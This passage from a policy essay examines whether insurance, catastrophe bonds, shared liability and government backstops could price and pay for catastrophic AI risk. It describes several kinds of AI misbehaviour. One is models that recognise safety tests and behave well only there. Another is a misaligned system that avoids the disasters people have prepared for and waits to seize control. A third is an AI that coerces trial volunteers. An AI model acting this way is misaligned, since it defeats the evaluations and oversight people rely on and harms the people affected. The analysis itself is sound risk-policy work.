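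Carpenter and colleagues admit that an AI catastrophe could be global, or could set off others, and would be much harder to describe than a bomb in Atlanta, but they argue that the consequences would often be familiar. An insurer that has estimated what a cyberattack on a cloud provider would cost can reuse much of that work for the same attack by an AI model. They also point out that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and it now has a healthy insurance market. The planning exercise can't have been the main reason, because it began only in 2016, after insurers had been selling terrorism cover for years with the government paying for most of the worst losses.

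An AI version could immediately help show how much silent cover insurers have already sold. Before an insurer could add up its losses from an escaped model, its lawyers would have to decide which policies covered them, and it is better to settle that before a catastrophe happens.

But the exercise estimates only the cost of an attack, and an insurer also needs to know how likely the attack is to set a price. This weakens Carpenter and colleagues' argument that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears of AI. If an insurer reports that a scenario would cost $240 billion without saying whether it expects that once in 50 years or once in 50 million, the figure could easily make people more afraid.

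### How *Dark Speculation* would add probabilities

Carpenter had already proposed a way to fill this gap with a different group of co-authors. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the fact that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Their method is meant to move disasters out of the last group before they happen. It has six steps:

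1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or part of the government, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into one figure for the risk.
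5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

In one hypothetical scenario, a terrorist asks an AI model for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory, and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. Five thousand people ride in those cars before the city shuts the subway down.

Underwriters might judge that an attack like this would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $20 billion, which adds 1/1,000 × $20 billion, or $20 million a year, to the total. If a second scenario, a power failure, has a 1 in 250 chance of happening each year and would cost $5 billion, it adds another $20 million. If real incidents happen four times a year and cost $15 million each, they add $60 million, bringing the total to $100 million a year. In general, the expected yearly loss is the sum of λ × ξ over every kind of event, where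 λ is how many times a year it is expected to happen and ξ is its average cost.

An analyst who counted only real incidents would estimate $60 million, and one who would have thought of half the imagined risk without the exercise would estimate $80 million. The paper's formula for this error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where π is the chance that the analyst would have noticed the risk without the exercise. For the second analyst, the error is (0.5 − 1) × $40 million, or −$20 million. The exercise is most useful at the beginning, when there are more obvious gaps to fill.

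Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is supposed to prevent exaggeration. Someone who has spent a month writing about a poisoned subway may come to think it likely, while an underwriter who had no part in writing the story can judge its probability to be close to zero. This separation would be hard to maintain for AI because, as Trout notes, almost all the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies. The people able to judge a story's probability may well be the ones who wrote it, or their colleagues.

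The stories should also include a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, a system that flagged the terrorist's question could have prompted the authorities to check nearby laboratories. An insurer could turn such points into policy conditions, such as requiring the developer to report suspicious requests within an hour, and these could help even if the insurer's probability estimates were wrong.

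Estimating the probabilities raises two problems. First, a specific attack, such as a bomb at a named corner in Atlanta at a stated hour, will almost certainly never happen, so underwriters have to estimate the chance of a whole class of similar attacks. The method adds up these classes, so its total depends on the boundaries between them. Second, no catastrophe has occurred that could correct the estimates. The mathematics allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero. If underwriters as a group are too optimistic about AI, repeating the exercise will make them more confident in the wrong answer.

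Carpenter and colleagues also assume that each kind of catastrophe has a finite average cost. Otherwise, the expected loss, λ times ξ, would be infinite no matter how rare the event was.

### A price for a loss with no average

An infinite average sounds like a mathematical curiosity, but it takes only a modest assumption to produce one. Suppose that a serious AI accident always costs at least $100 million, and that the chance of its costing more than x is

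P(loss > x) = ($100 million / x)^0.7

Half of these accidents would cost less than about $270 million. About 20% would cost more than $1 billion, 4% more than $10 billion, and 0.8% more than $100 billion. A loss ten times larger is only five times rarer, so larger losses add more to the average than smaller ones do, and the average grows without limit as larger losses are included. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

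Trout and colleagues warn that pooling risks stops working when the distribution of losses has a heavy enough tail. In this example, ten accidents would typically cost about 27 times as much as one, because the single worst accident would account for most of the total. An insurer that didn't cap its payouts would be worse off with more customers.

A policy limit changes this. An insurer with a limit of L pays the first $100 million of any accident, and pays each further dollar only if the loss is large enough to reach it. Adding up those chances, in millions of dollars, gives

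Expected payment = 100 + (100 / 0.3) × ((L / 100)^0.3 − 1)

For a $300 million limit, this comes to about $230 million per accident. Higher limits cost more, but the increase is slow:

| Policy limit | Insurer's expected payment per accident |
|---|---|
| $300 million | $230 million |
| $1 billion | $430 million |
| $10 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5.0 billion |

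Real losses are finite, because there is a limit to what the world can lose and what a developer can pay. But the average loss depends heavily on the maximum, which nobody can work out from small accidents. The average would be $2.4 billion if the largest possible loss were $100 billion, and $5 billion if it were $1 trillion.

The insurer with the $300 million limit needs to know only the yearly chance of an accident and the $230 million, not the maximum. If it charges 8% of the limit, in the middle of the range Trout heard from insurers, the premium is $24 million. That is 10.4% of the $230 million, so an outsider might conclude that the insurer expects a serious accident about once every ten years.

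That would be right only if the whole premium went towards expected claims. If half of it did, in line with insurers' usual target, $12 million would be for claims and the implied chance of an accident would be 5.2% a year. If large charges for uncertainty and capital left only a fifth for expected claims, the implied chance would be 2.1%. A $24 million premium is therefore consistent with anything from one accident in ten years to one in almost fifty. The accident rates economists have inferred from nuclear premiums have the same problem.

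The premium contains even less information about the worst outcomes. Changing the 0.7 in the formula to 1.5 makes very large losses much rarer. The average loss becomes finite, at $300 million, and only 1 accident in about 32,000 costs more than $100 billion, compared with 1 in about 126 before. Yet the expected payment under the $300 million limit falls only from $230 million to $185 million. An insurer unsure which formula is right would quote roughly the same price under either. It can quote a price at all because the limit lets it ignore how likely the largest losses are, which is what people worried about catastrophe most want to know.

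### Models that change, and models that notice tests

A model of AI risk may go out of date within a single policy year, whereas a hurricane model built in January is still useful in December. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would be eight times longer by the end of a one-year policy. The danger need not grow as fast, and better safeguards could reduce it. But if the yearly chance of an accident started at 1% and doubled every four months, it would average about 3.4% over the year, and an insurer that set its price from the starting figure would charge less than a third of what it should.

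A new model can also change the risk for customers who have never used it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it and shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Every cyber insurer had priced its policies before anyone knew that a model could find such flaws in the software its customers were running.

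An insurer could respond by selling shorter policies or by reserving the right to change the price when a developer finishes a stronger model. It would then need a quick way to judge the new model. Trout and colleagues suggest using test results as a substitute for claims history. Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that for this to work, insurers need to know how a test score relates to the frequency of losses, how large those losses would be, and how they add up across many customers. He hasn't seen anyone demonstrate this publicly.

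The tests are even less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose an insurer gives a model 1,000 opportunities to break out of its container, and it takes none of them. Normally, the insurer could be 95% confident that the model would break out less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model recognized 900 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 would count, and the insurer could rule out only a rate above 3%. It also wouldn't know which 100 they were. If the model behaved well because it recognized every test, the insurer couldn't rule out any rate.

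In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system would learn which disasters people had imagined and prepared for, and choose a different one. Terrorists also adapt to what defenders expect, but they usually can't read the defenders' plans. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret. An insurer could do this more easily than a government agency that publishes its scenarios every year, but outsiders then couldn't tell whether the insurer had overlooked an obvious danger when it set the price.

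## Who could pay for losses on the scale of superintelligence?

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, have publicly ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Trout expects insurers to sell a developer at most about $500 million of coverage without government help, which would pay for almost none of the harm in such a disaster.

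### How much money insurers have

Trout looked for the upper limit of what private insurers could cover. The largest single policies he found, for airlines and operators of nuclear plants, pay out a few billion dollars at most. Some companies hold several such policies, but he is certain that no company's total cover exceeds $20 billion.

Insurers have since begun to offer more cover because of the boom in data centers. S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* reports that some large insurers will now cover a single data center for a few billion dollars. Others offer far less. Insurance Business' *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* puts Munich Re's limit for one construction project at about $250 million, and reports that $10 billion of cover on one site takes 40 or more insurers. Insurers know much more about fire and hail than about escaped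 models, so Trout's $20 billion still looks like a generous upper limit on cover for AI.

The industry as a whole has much more money. An insurer's surplus is what it has left after subtracting everything it expects to owe. Trout put the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and businesses, at about $1.1 trillion. It had grown to $1.30 trillion by the middle of 2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). But this money backs every policy those insurers have sold. Trout roughly estimates that the limits on those policies total between $30 trillion and $45 trillion. Insurers can promise that much only because they don't expect everyone to claim at once.

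To compare this with a mass killing, we need a dollar value for a death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, somewhat less than the estimated $16 trillion that covid cost the United States.

| Loss | Compared with a $500 million policy | Compared with American insurers' surplus |
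|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 40 times as large | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | 2,000 times as large | 77% |
| A million deaths ($14.2 trillion) | 28,400 times as large | About 11 times as large |

Courts often award less than $14.2 million for a death, and many families would never win a case. But even at $1 million each, a million deaths would cost $1 trillion, and insurers that paid that much would have little left for other claims, such as those from a hurricane.

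Insurers could afford the $20 billion loss, since American insurers expect to pay almost six times that for natural disasters in an average year, but it would be hard to get them to commit the money to one AI developer. A broker could in theory build the cover in layers, with 80 insurers each promising $250 million. The developer would pay a premium of $1.6 billion a year if the rate were 8% of the limit, the middle of the range Trout heard from insurers. The insurers would pay when a court found the developer liable or when the insurers agreed to a settlement. Most of them would leave the inspection to the lead underwriter, because each would provide only an eightieth of the cover.

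Spreading the policy among many insurers also protects them less than it would against a fire, because an AI catastrophe could hurt all their investments at once. Trout and colleagues note that since ChatGPT came out, the leading AI companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. An insurer that had never sold an AI policy could still lose a lot of money if those companies' shares collapsed.

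### Selling the risk to investors

Investors have far more money than insurers do, and a catastrophe bond can draw on some of it. Suppose five developers issue a $400 million bond that pays 12% a year. Investors put $400 million into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developers pay them $48 million a year. If a defined AI disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the $400 million to pay for the damage. If it doesn't, investors get their money back when the bond ends.

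*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes bonds of roughly this size. Weil is a law professor, and Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could profit from the idea. They assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and would want that 2% plus another four to six times as much for taking on an unfamiliar risk, for a total yearly payment of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required such bonds and investors came to trust them.

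That is still at most a quarter of the $20 billion loss, and the money is expensive because the bond's $400 million backs only one promise, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies. Trout and colleagues say that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

For outsiders, the main attraction of a bond is that investors can resell it, whereas nobody trades insurance policies. If the yield on a secretive developer's own bond (the return a new buyer would get) jumped from 12% to 18% in the week the developer finished training a model, outsiders would learn that people with money at stake had become more worried, without seeing any of the evidence. The level of the yield would be harder to interpret. Under Reti and Weil's formula, a 12% return implies an expected loss of 1.7% a year if investors want six times the expected loss on top of the expected loss itself,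 and 4% if they want only two times the expected loss on top.

But the bond's price can only reflect what investors know. Reti and Weil accept this, and say developers would have to publish technical measures of risk and submit to outside audits before anyone would buy. The audits would inform an index of each developer's safety, and developers with worse scores would pay investors a surcharge. A developer that refused to publish its evidence might let the auditors see everything and release only the score. Investors would then be trading mostly on that score, and the bond's price would add little information. Trout and colleagues are also skeptical, because AI companies know so much more than the market and somebody still has to do a costly assessment. AIUC sells a competing product, but this objection seems right to me.

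Reti and Weil also have to define the disaster that triggers payment. If the bond pays when a court awards damages, the trigger is accurate but victims may wait for years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a stated amount of resources, would release the money faster. But it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe, and the only record of it might be in the developer's logs, so investors would want an independent examiner with the right to read them. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass some total, but then a careless developer would share the cost of its failure with careful ones. Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court decides later who gets it.

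Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida rarely moves the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so an investor who owned both AI catastrophe bonds and technology shares could lose money on both. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could bet against those shares when they buy the bonds. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that nobody understood what would trigger a payout.

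### Making competitors pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, its competitors should pay the rest. American states already do something similar with insurers. When one fails, state guaranty associations make healthy insurers pay its claims.

Suppose a developer causes $200 billion of harm and can pay $50 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its competitors would owe the other $150 billion, in proportion to the risk each posed. A competitor that accounted for 40% of their combined risk would owe $60 billion. Any developer facing that much liability would want to know what its rivals were training.

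The law would set the trigger and the formula. Friedman suggests basing each company's share on how much computing power it uses, how large its models are, and how much revenue it earns from AI. A developer that sells nothing would still owe a share based on its computing power and model size. An agency could check these figures without seeing anything very secret, but under a formula like this, a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size.

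Competitors would therefore have to do the real inspecting, but few developers would let a rival look at an unreleased model. Developers could instead hire a common inspector, as the nuclear utilities did when they set up INPO. Friedman expects they might also form a mutual insurer or agree on safety practices and audits. He thinks such agreements would probably survive a challenge under competition law, but he favors a congressional exemption to be sure.

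Making competitors pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money keeps that developer's incentive to be careful as strong as possible. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could interrupt useful safety research or send the company's staff and models to a less scrupulous buyer. The law could instead make competitors pay once damages pass a fixed amount, perhaps as a loan that the responsible developer must repay.

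The plan depends on a court finding someone liable, and it doesn't raise enough money for the worst cases. Weil, replying to a reader of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, estimated that spreading liability more widely would raise the largest harm anyone could pay for by less than a factor of ten. In 2025 Trout put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. Together they could pay $150 billion, but they might not be able to pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe that had also wrecked their share prices, and they could not pay $14.2 trillion.

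### What the government could promise

Only a government could come close to paying for a million deaths, and even the United States would struggle. Federal revenue was a little over $5 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so paying $14.2 trillion would take nearly three years of revenue.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three levels of cover. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the largest losses. Trout and colleagues favor a similar arrangement, modeled on the layers of cover for nuclear accidents.

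Congress would have to decide how much a federal program for AI losses could pay. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that the terrorism program limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, and that Congress could choose a different limit for AI. With the same limit, the AI program would cover at most a tenth of a $1 trillion loss.

An official would also have to decide what counts as an AI catastrophe. Under the terrorism program, the Treasury secretary must certify an attack before the government pays, and the Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. AI would produce harder cases, because criminals who asked a chatbot for help before shutting down a power grid might have succeeded without it. To judge, the official would need the developer's transcripts and probably experts to interpret them.

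The usual objection to a government backstop is that taxpayers would carry the losses while shareholders kept the profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises this concern and says few scholars want the state to cover AI harms entirely, except where the government is deeply involved in the activity or benefits directly from it. The terrorism program, which charges insurers nothing in advance, shows the problem on a smaller scale. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the program has made policyholders less careful. A backstop also gives insurers less reason to inspect developers. If the government pays 80 cents of each further dollar of loss, the insurer saves only 20 cents by preventing it.

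Trout and colleagues reply that the government is already exposed to these losses, because it can't credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. If it openly promises to help, it can ask for security measures, disclosure or fees in return. The nuclear program has earned the government a modest profit.

The government could also give insurers information they can't get elsewhere. It runs classified tests of whether AI models would help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Trout and colleagues suggest sharing summary scores with insurers. An underwriter could then charge more to cover a model that scored badly, without learning anything about how to build the weapon.

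### Charging developers in advance

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to cover the largest losses in exchange for fees based on risk. Every developer would pay a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size, even if it had no products.

A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts would estimate how likely it was in a yearly survey. Most of these experts would be independent, but developers would have to take part too. Trout wants to pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

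For example, the survey might ask experts whether a model of a given size has more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster, and what share of the other experts will say yes. Suppose they predict on average that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes earn a bonus because their answer was twice as common as predicted, while those who said no lose out because theirs was less common than predicted, at 70% instead of 85%. An expert who has seen alarming test results will probably give a higher estimate than others of how many colleagues are alarmed. That expert therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, and does best by answering honestly.

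The scheme would appeal to a secretive company because it could reveal how dangerous it thinks its work is without revealing why or having its laboratory inspected. But developers would have a reason to understate the risk, since a higher estimate means a higher fee. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when calculating its own fee, so that telling the truth about the risks could raise its competitors' fees but not its own. He would fine developers that colluded and reward whistleblowers.

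In this design, honest answers pay only if people expect most others to be honest, which is why Trout wants independent experts to make up the great majority. But those experts haven't seen the confidential evidence, so the result would mostly reflect what outsiders already believed. The method also cannot check anyone's answer against reality. Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing.

The fee would depend heavily on the survey's estimate of the risk. If the survey put the chance of a disaster that killed a million people at 1 in 100,000 for each training run, the fee would be $142 million, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be $14.2 billion. The survey would also have to distinguish between developers. Trout's sample question mentions only the amount of computing power used for training, so careful and careless companies that used the same amount would pay the same fee. He criticizes the government's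 nuclear fees for a similar fault, because they depended on a plant's power output and gave operators no reason to run it more safely.

Trout would use some of the revenue to match what developers spend on safety research. The matching would be much more generous for projects that several developers support, which encourages research that is useful to everyone. Under the formula he borrows, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which $12 million would come from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

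### When nobody is left to claim

Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction, because no one would be left to file a claim or pay it. If humanity permanently lost control to AI systems, people might survive, but no court could make the developer pay them.

A law that only required developers to buy private extinction cover would achieve nothing. An insurer could sell the cover for a dollar because it would never have to pay a claim, and competition would push every other insurer towards the same price. Catastrophe bonds have the same defect. Investors lose nothing extra on a bond if the disaster kills them, so they would not demand a higher yield for the risk of extinction, and a low yield would not be evidence that the risk was small.

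A government could still charge for the risk. Trout describes such a premium as a tax that makes developers bear the cost of the danger they impose on others. Its size depends on the value assigned to human lives. Valuing 8 billion people at $14.2 million each gives about $114 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all would mean a tax of $114 billion. This calculation applies an American figure to the whole world and leaves out people not yet born, but even with a lower value per life, a tiny probability would produce a huge tax.

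### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would collect this money through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless behavior. Weil wants courts to award them when an AI system causes an ordinary injury that reveals a risk of something much worse.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it tricks or coerces people into joining, and some of them become seriously ill. The developer evidently didn't have the control over the system that it thought it had, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done far more damage. Weil gives a formula for each victim's share of the punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

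S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for. C_P is the victim's own compensation, and C_T is the total harm from the system that courts can compensate. E_P measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is connected to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of this injury would also halve the chance of extinction, and 0.2 if they would reduce the chance of extinction by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

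Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, so N is $114 billion. It did $100 million of ordinary harm, including $1 million to one patient. If that patient's injuries are as closely connected to the danger as the average harm, the patient would receive 1% of N, or $1.14 billion, in punitive damages.

An award this large creates the problem it was supposed to solve, because the patients together would be owed $114 billion, which would bankrupt most developers. Making the award larger has no further effect on a developer it would already bankrupt. The scheme works best for risks small enough that developers can pay for them. At a risk of one in a billion, the total would be $114 million, which nearly any frontier developer could afford.

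The figures would also be very hard to agree on. Weil hopes tests could estimate whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. But in a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said more than 50%. These figures are for AI in general, not for a single model, but they suggest how far apart expert witnesses' estimates might be. If a jury settled on a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the damages would rise from $114 billion to $114 trillion.

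The law is another obstacle. Weil acknowledges that courts have never based punitive damages on harm that didn't happen, and thinks legislation is more likely to change this than a court ruling. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and the patient above would get 1,140 times. Trout adds that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research.

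Several large states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurers to pay a policyholder's punitive damages. A developer there would have to pay them itself, so its insurer would have no reason to look for the faults that lead to them. Trout and colleagues mention that limiting or banning punitive damages could make AI liability easier to insure, though Weil, a co-author of that report, wants to expand them.

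The most serious objection is that there may be no near misses. Weil concedes that his approach would do little if developers expected few small accidents before a catastrophe. He also accepts that it might lead them to eliminate the small accidents without making the catastrophe much less likely. A developer could train a model to stop misbehaving in ways that produce lawsuits without fixing the underlying fault. Weil responds by giving heavy weight to how closely each injury is connected to the larger danger, but courts would find this the hardest number to estimate.

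### Does preventing smaller disasters prevent the worst ones?

Proponents of AI insurance have a simpler answer to uninsurable risks. If the worst disasters have the same causes as smaller, insurable ones, then preventing the smaller ones will also help prevent the worst. Trout says this holds to the extent that the two kinds of risk are correlated. Weil goes further in his 2026 essay, arguing that both kinds call for largely the same precautions: protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what they do.

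The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, because a much more dangerous model might escape from a test in the same way. An insurer that had required better containment to avoid a $100 million claim would also have reduced that danger, even if it had never considered extinction.

An insurer whose policy caps its payouts would choose precautions by how much they reduce those payouts. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $500 million and is considering two safety measures, each of which costs $3 million a year. Better monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%, saving the insurer an expected $5 million a year. Research into whether the model is hiding its aims would halve a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Using the government's value for a life, the research is worth $710 million a year to society, but it would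 save the insurer only $25,000 a year, so the insurer would require the monitoring and not the research.

The two kinds of risk could move in opposite directions. A model that aimed to take control, and was capable of waiting until it could succeed, would cause no small accidents in the meantime. Its developer would have an excellent claims record, and the insurer might offer a discount. Weil doesn't claim that insurers would catch a case like this. He writes that for the most extreme risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government keep monitoring dangers not reflected in the premium.

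## Which rules would make insurers inspect developers thoroughly?

How thoroughly an insurer inspects a developer depends largely on how much the insurer could lose. Legislators can change that amount, and can also decide who may sell the policy and when victims can sue. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout tries to work out which of these choices would lead to thorough inspection.

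### When insurance makes an industry safer

Trout first asks how careful an industry would be without insurance, because insurance can help more where companies would be less careful. He considers how the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the expectation of a government rescue after a disaster could each make a developer less careful.

The insurer still has to inspect the developers. Inspecting five large companies costs much less than inspecting 5,000 small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million.

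The kind of accident matters too. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance which suggest that cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes makes companies more careless, while cover for rare and expensive accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, makes them safer. He thinks this is because an insurer can learn about small losses from claims, but has to study a possible catastrophe in advance. These studies are probably the best evidence for his view, although storage tanks are simple, and an insurer can learn a lot about one from its age and material.

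He is less hopeful about harm that appears long after its cause. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the lawsuits came decades later, too late for a higher premium to change anyone's behavior. An underwriter may also be tempted to sell such cover cheaply and leave the claims to a successor. A flaw in an AI model could easily stay hidden until after a one-year policy ends, though it might not take decades to emerge.

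Trout finds that specialist insurers prevent losses better than general ones, and that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, which their policyholders own. He also prefers an insurer with no competitors, because nobody can undercut it after it has paid to make a customer safer.

The framework doesn't measure how large any of these effects are. Trout says he relies mainly on theory and gave the empirical research only a cursory look. One study he cites shows why the effects are hard to measure. American drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer still. If developers could choose whether to let an insurer inspect them, the careful ones would probably volunteer first, which is one reason to make insurance compulsory.

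### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Trout compares a requirement that he thinks would achieve very little with one that he favors:

| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| What it must cover | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Specific catastrophes named in the law |
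| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the named catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's finances | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as an A from AM Best |

He expects that several insurers would compete to sell broad cover. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, do modest checking, and wait for claims to show whether they had charged enough. The largest developers would use their captives, so no outside insurer would examine them.

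How much inspection an insurer could afford under each requirement depends on the premium. Technology companies typically pay between 0.3% and 3% of the policy's limit each year for insurance against faulty products and services. At 3%, a $100 million policy would bring in $3 million a year. If the insurer spent a twentieth of that on inspection, it would have $150,000, less than the roughly $260,000 it might cost to repeat METR's investigation of a single question at Anthropic. A $2 billion policy at 8% of the limit would bring in $160 million, and a twentieth of that, $8 million, would pay for about 30 such investigations.

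But insurers might refuse to sell the $2 billion policy. The prices Trout heard, 6% to 10% of the limit, were for at most a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he doubts that anyone would sell much more than $500 million. A law that required $2 billion of cover and did nothing else could therefore stop frontier development. Trout calls that outcome a "pyrrhic victory", so his proposal also needs a new kind of insurer.

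Even a $2 billion limit wouldn't give an insurer much reason to care about the very worst outcomes. The $3 million research into hidden aims would save an insurer only $25,000 a year with a $500 million limit, and $100,000 with a $2 billion limit. Trout argues that above some level of damages, more liability would hardly change how much anyone spends on safety. That may be true of precautions that also prevent smaller accidents, but not of this research, which would pay for itself only with a limit of at least $60 billion.

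The narrow requirement could cover a developer that sells nothing, if the law defines the frontier by the models a company trains and not by its revenue. The government would also have to know that the company exists. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers of frontier models, which would help with this.

### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Trout suggests two institutions that could supply the missing cover. The first is a mutual owned by the frontier developers, much like the one that insures nuclear operators' own property. In their September 2026 essay, Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose that the mutual enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and fund shared safety research. All three work for AIUC, which could profit from such a scheme.

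The second is a joint underwriting association, a pool that the state makes insurers join so that customers can buy cover that no insurer wants to sell. Trout would use the pool as a threat. If the developers failed to organize a mutual, they would have to buy from the pool, which would charge more than a mutual and probably do less to prevent accidents.

A mutual would need a lot of money from the start. Suppose five developers each pay $160 million a year. Ignoring expenses, the mutual would need two and a half years to collect enough for one $2 billion claim. Until then it would depend on reinsurance or on its members' promises to pay more after an accident. If it could demand ten times the yearly premium, as the nuclear mutual can, the five could owe up to $8 billion. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four could still owe up to $6.4 billion, so members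 would have good reason to check one another's safety practices.

Developers would also like to know about one another's models for commercial reasons. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear utilities do with INPO. But utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories when they set up INPO, so a visiting engineer could learn how another plant maintained its valves without harming that plant's business. An engineer from OpenAI who spent a month studying Anthropic's unreleased models would learn things that are very valuable to OpenAI. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) compares its plan for developers to watch one another with the mutuals of large law firms, which compete for clients and also have secrets to keep. Law firms are a closer match than utilities, although their precautions against malpractice are probably worth little to a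 competitor.

The safest arrangement would be for the mutual to employ its own inspectors, bar them from working for a member for some years after they leave, and show its board only ratings and required changes. But it would then lose much of the borrowed expertise that Trout counts among a mutual's advantages. A compulsory pool would avoid the problem, because insurers would own it and no developer would sit on its board. But the pool would have to hire people who understand frontier AI, and most of them work for the developers.

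Competition law is a second obstacle for a mutual. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say privately that their companies' lawyers discourage cooperation on safety because of antitrust risk. In late 2024 the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on how competitors may work together. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this kind of legal uncertainty can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

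Trout replies that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, as long as they don't take part in a boycott. The mutual therefore couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. But the act protects only the "business of insurance", which the Supreme Court has interpreted narrowly. Setting premiums according to risk would probably qualify. An agreement that no member would train a model above a certain size looks much more like competitors restricting output, even if they wrote it into an insurance policy.

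The developers could describe their plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would object. ProMarket points out that the department answered such requests quickly during the covid pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together. A favorable letter doesn't rule out a later lawsuit, but it makes one much less likely. In February 2026 the agencies began asking for comments on new guidelines. A compulsory pool would have less need for advance guidance, because the developers wouldn't have to agree on anything with one another and state regulators would supervise the insurers.

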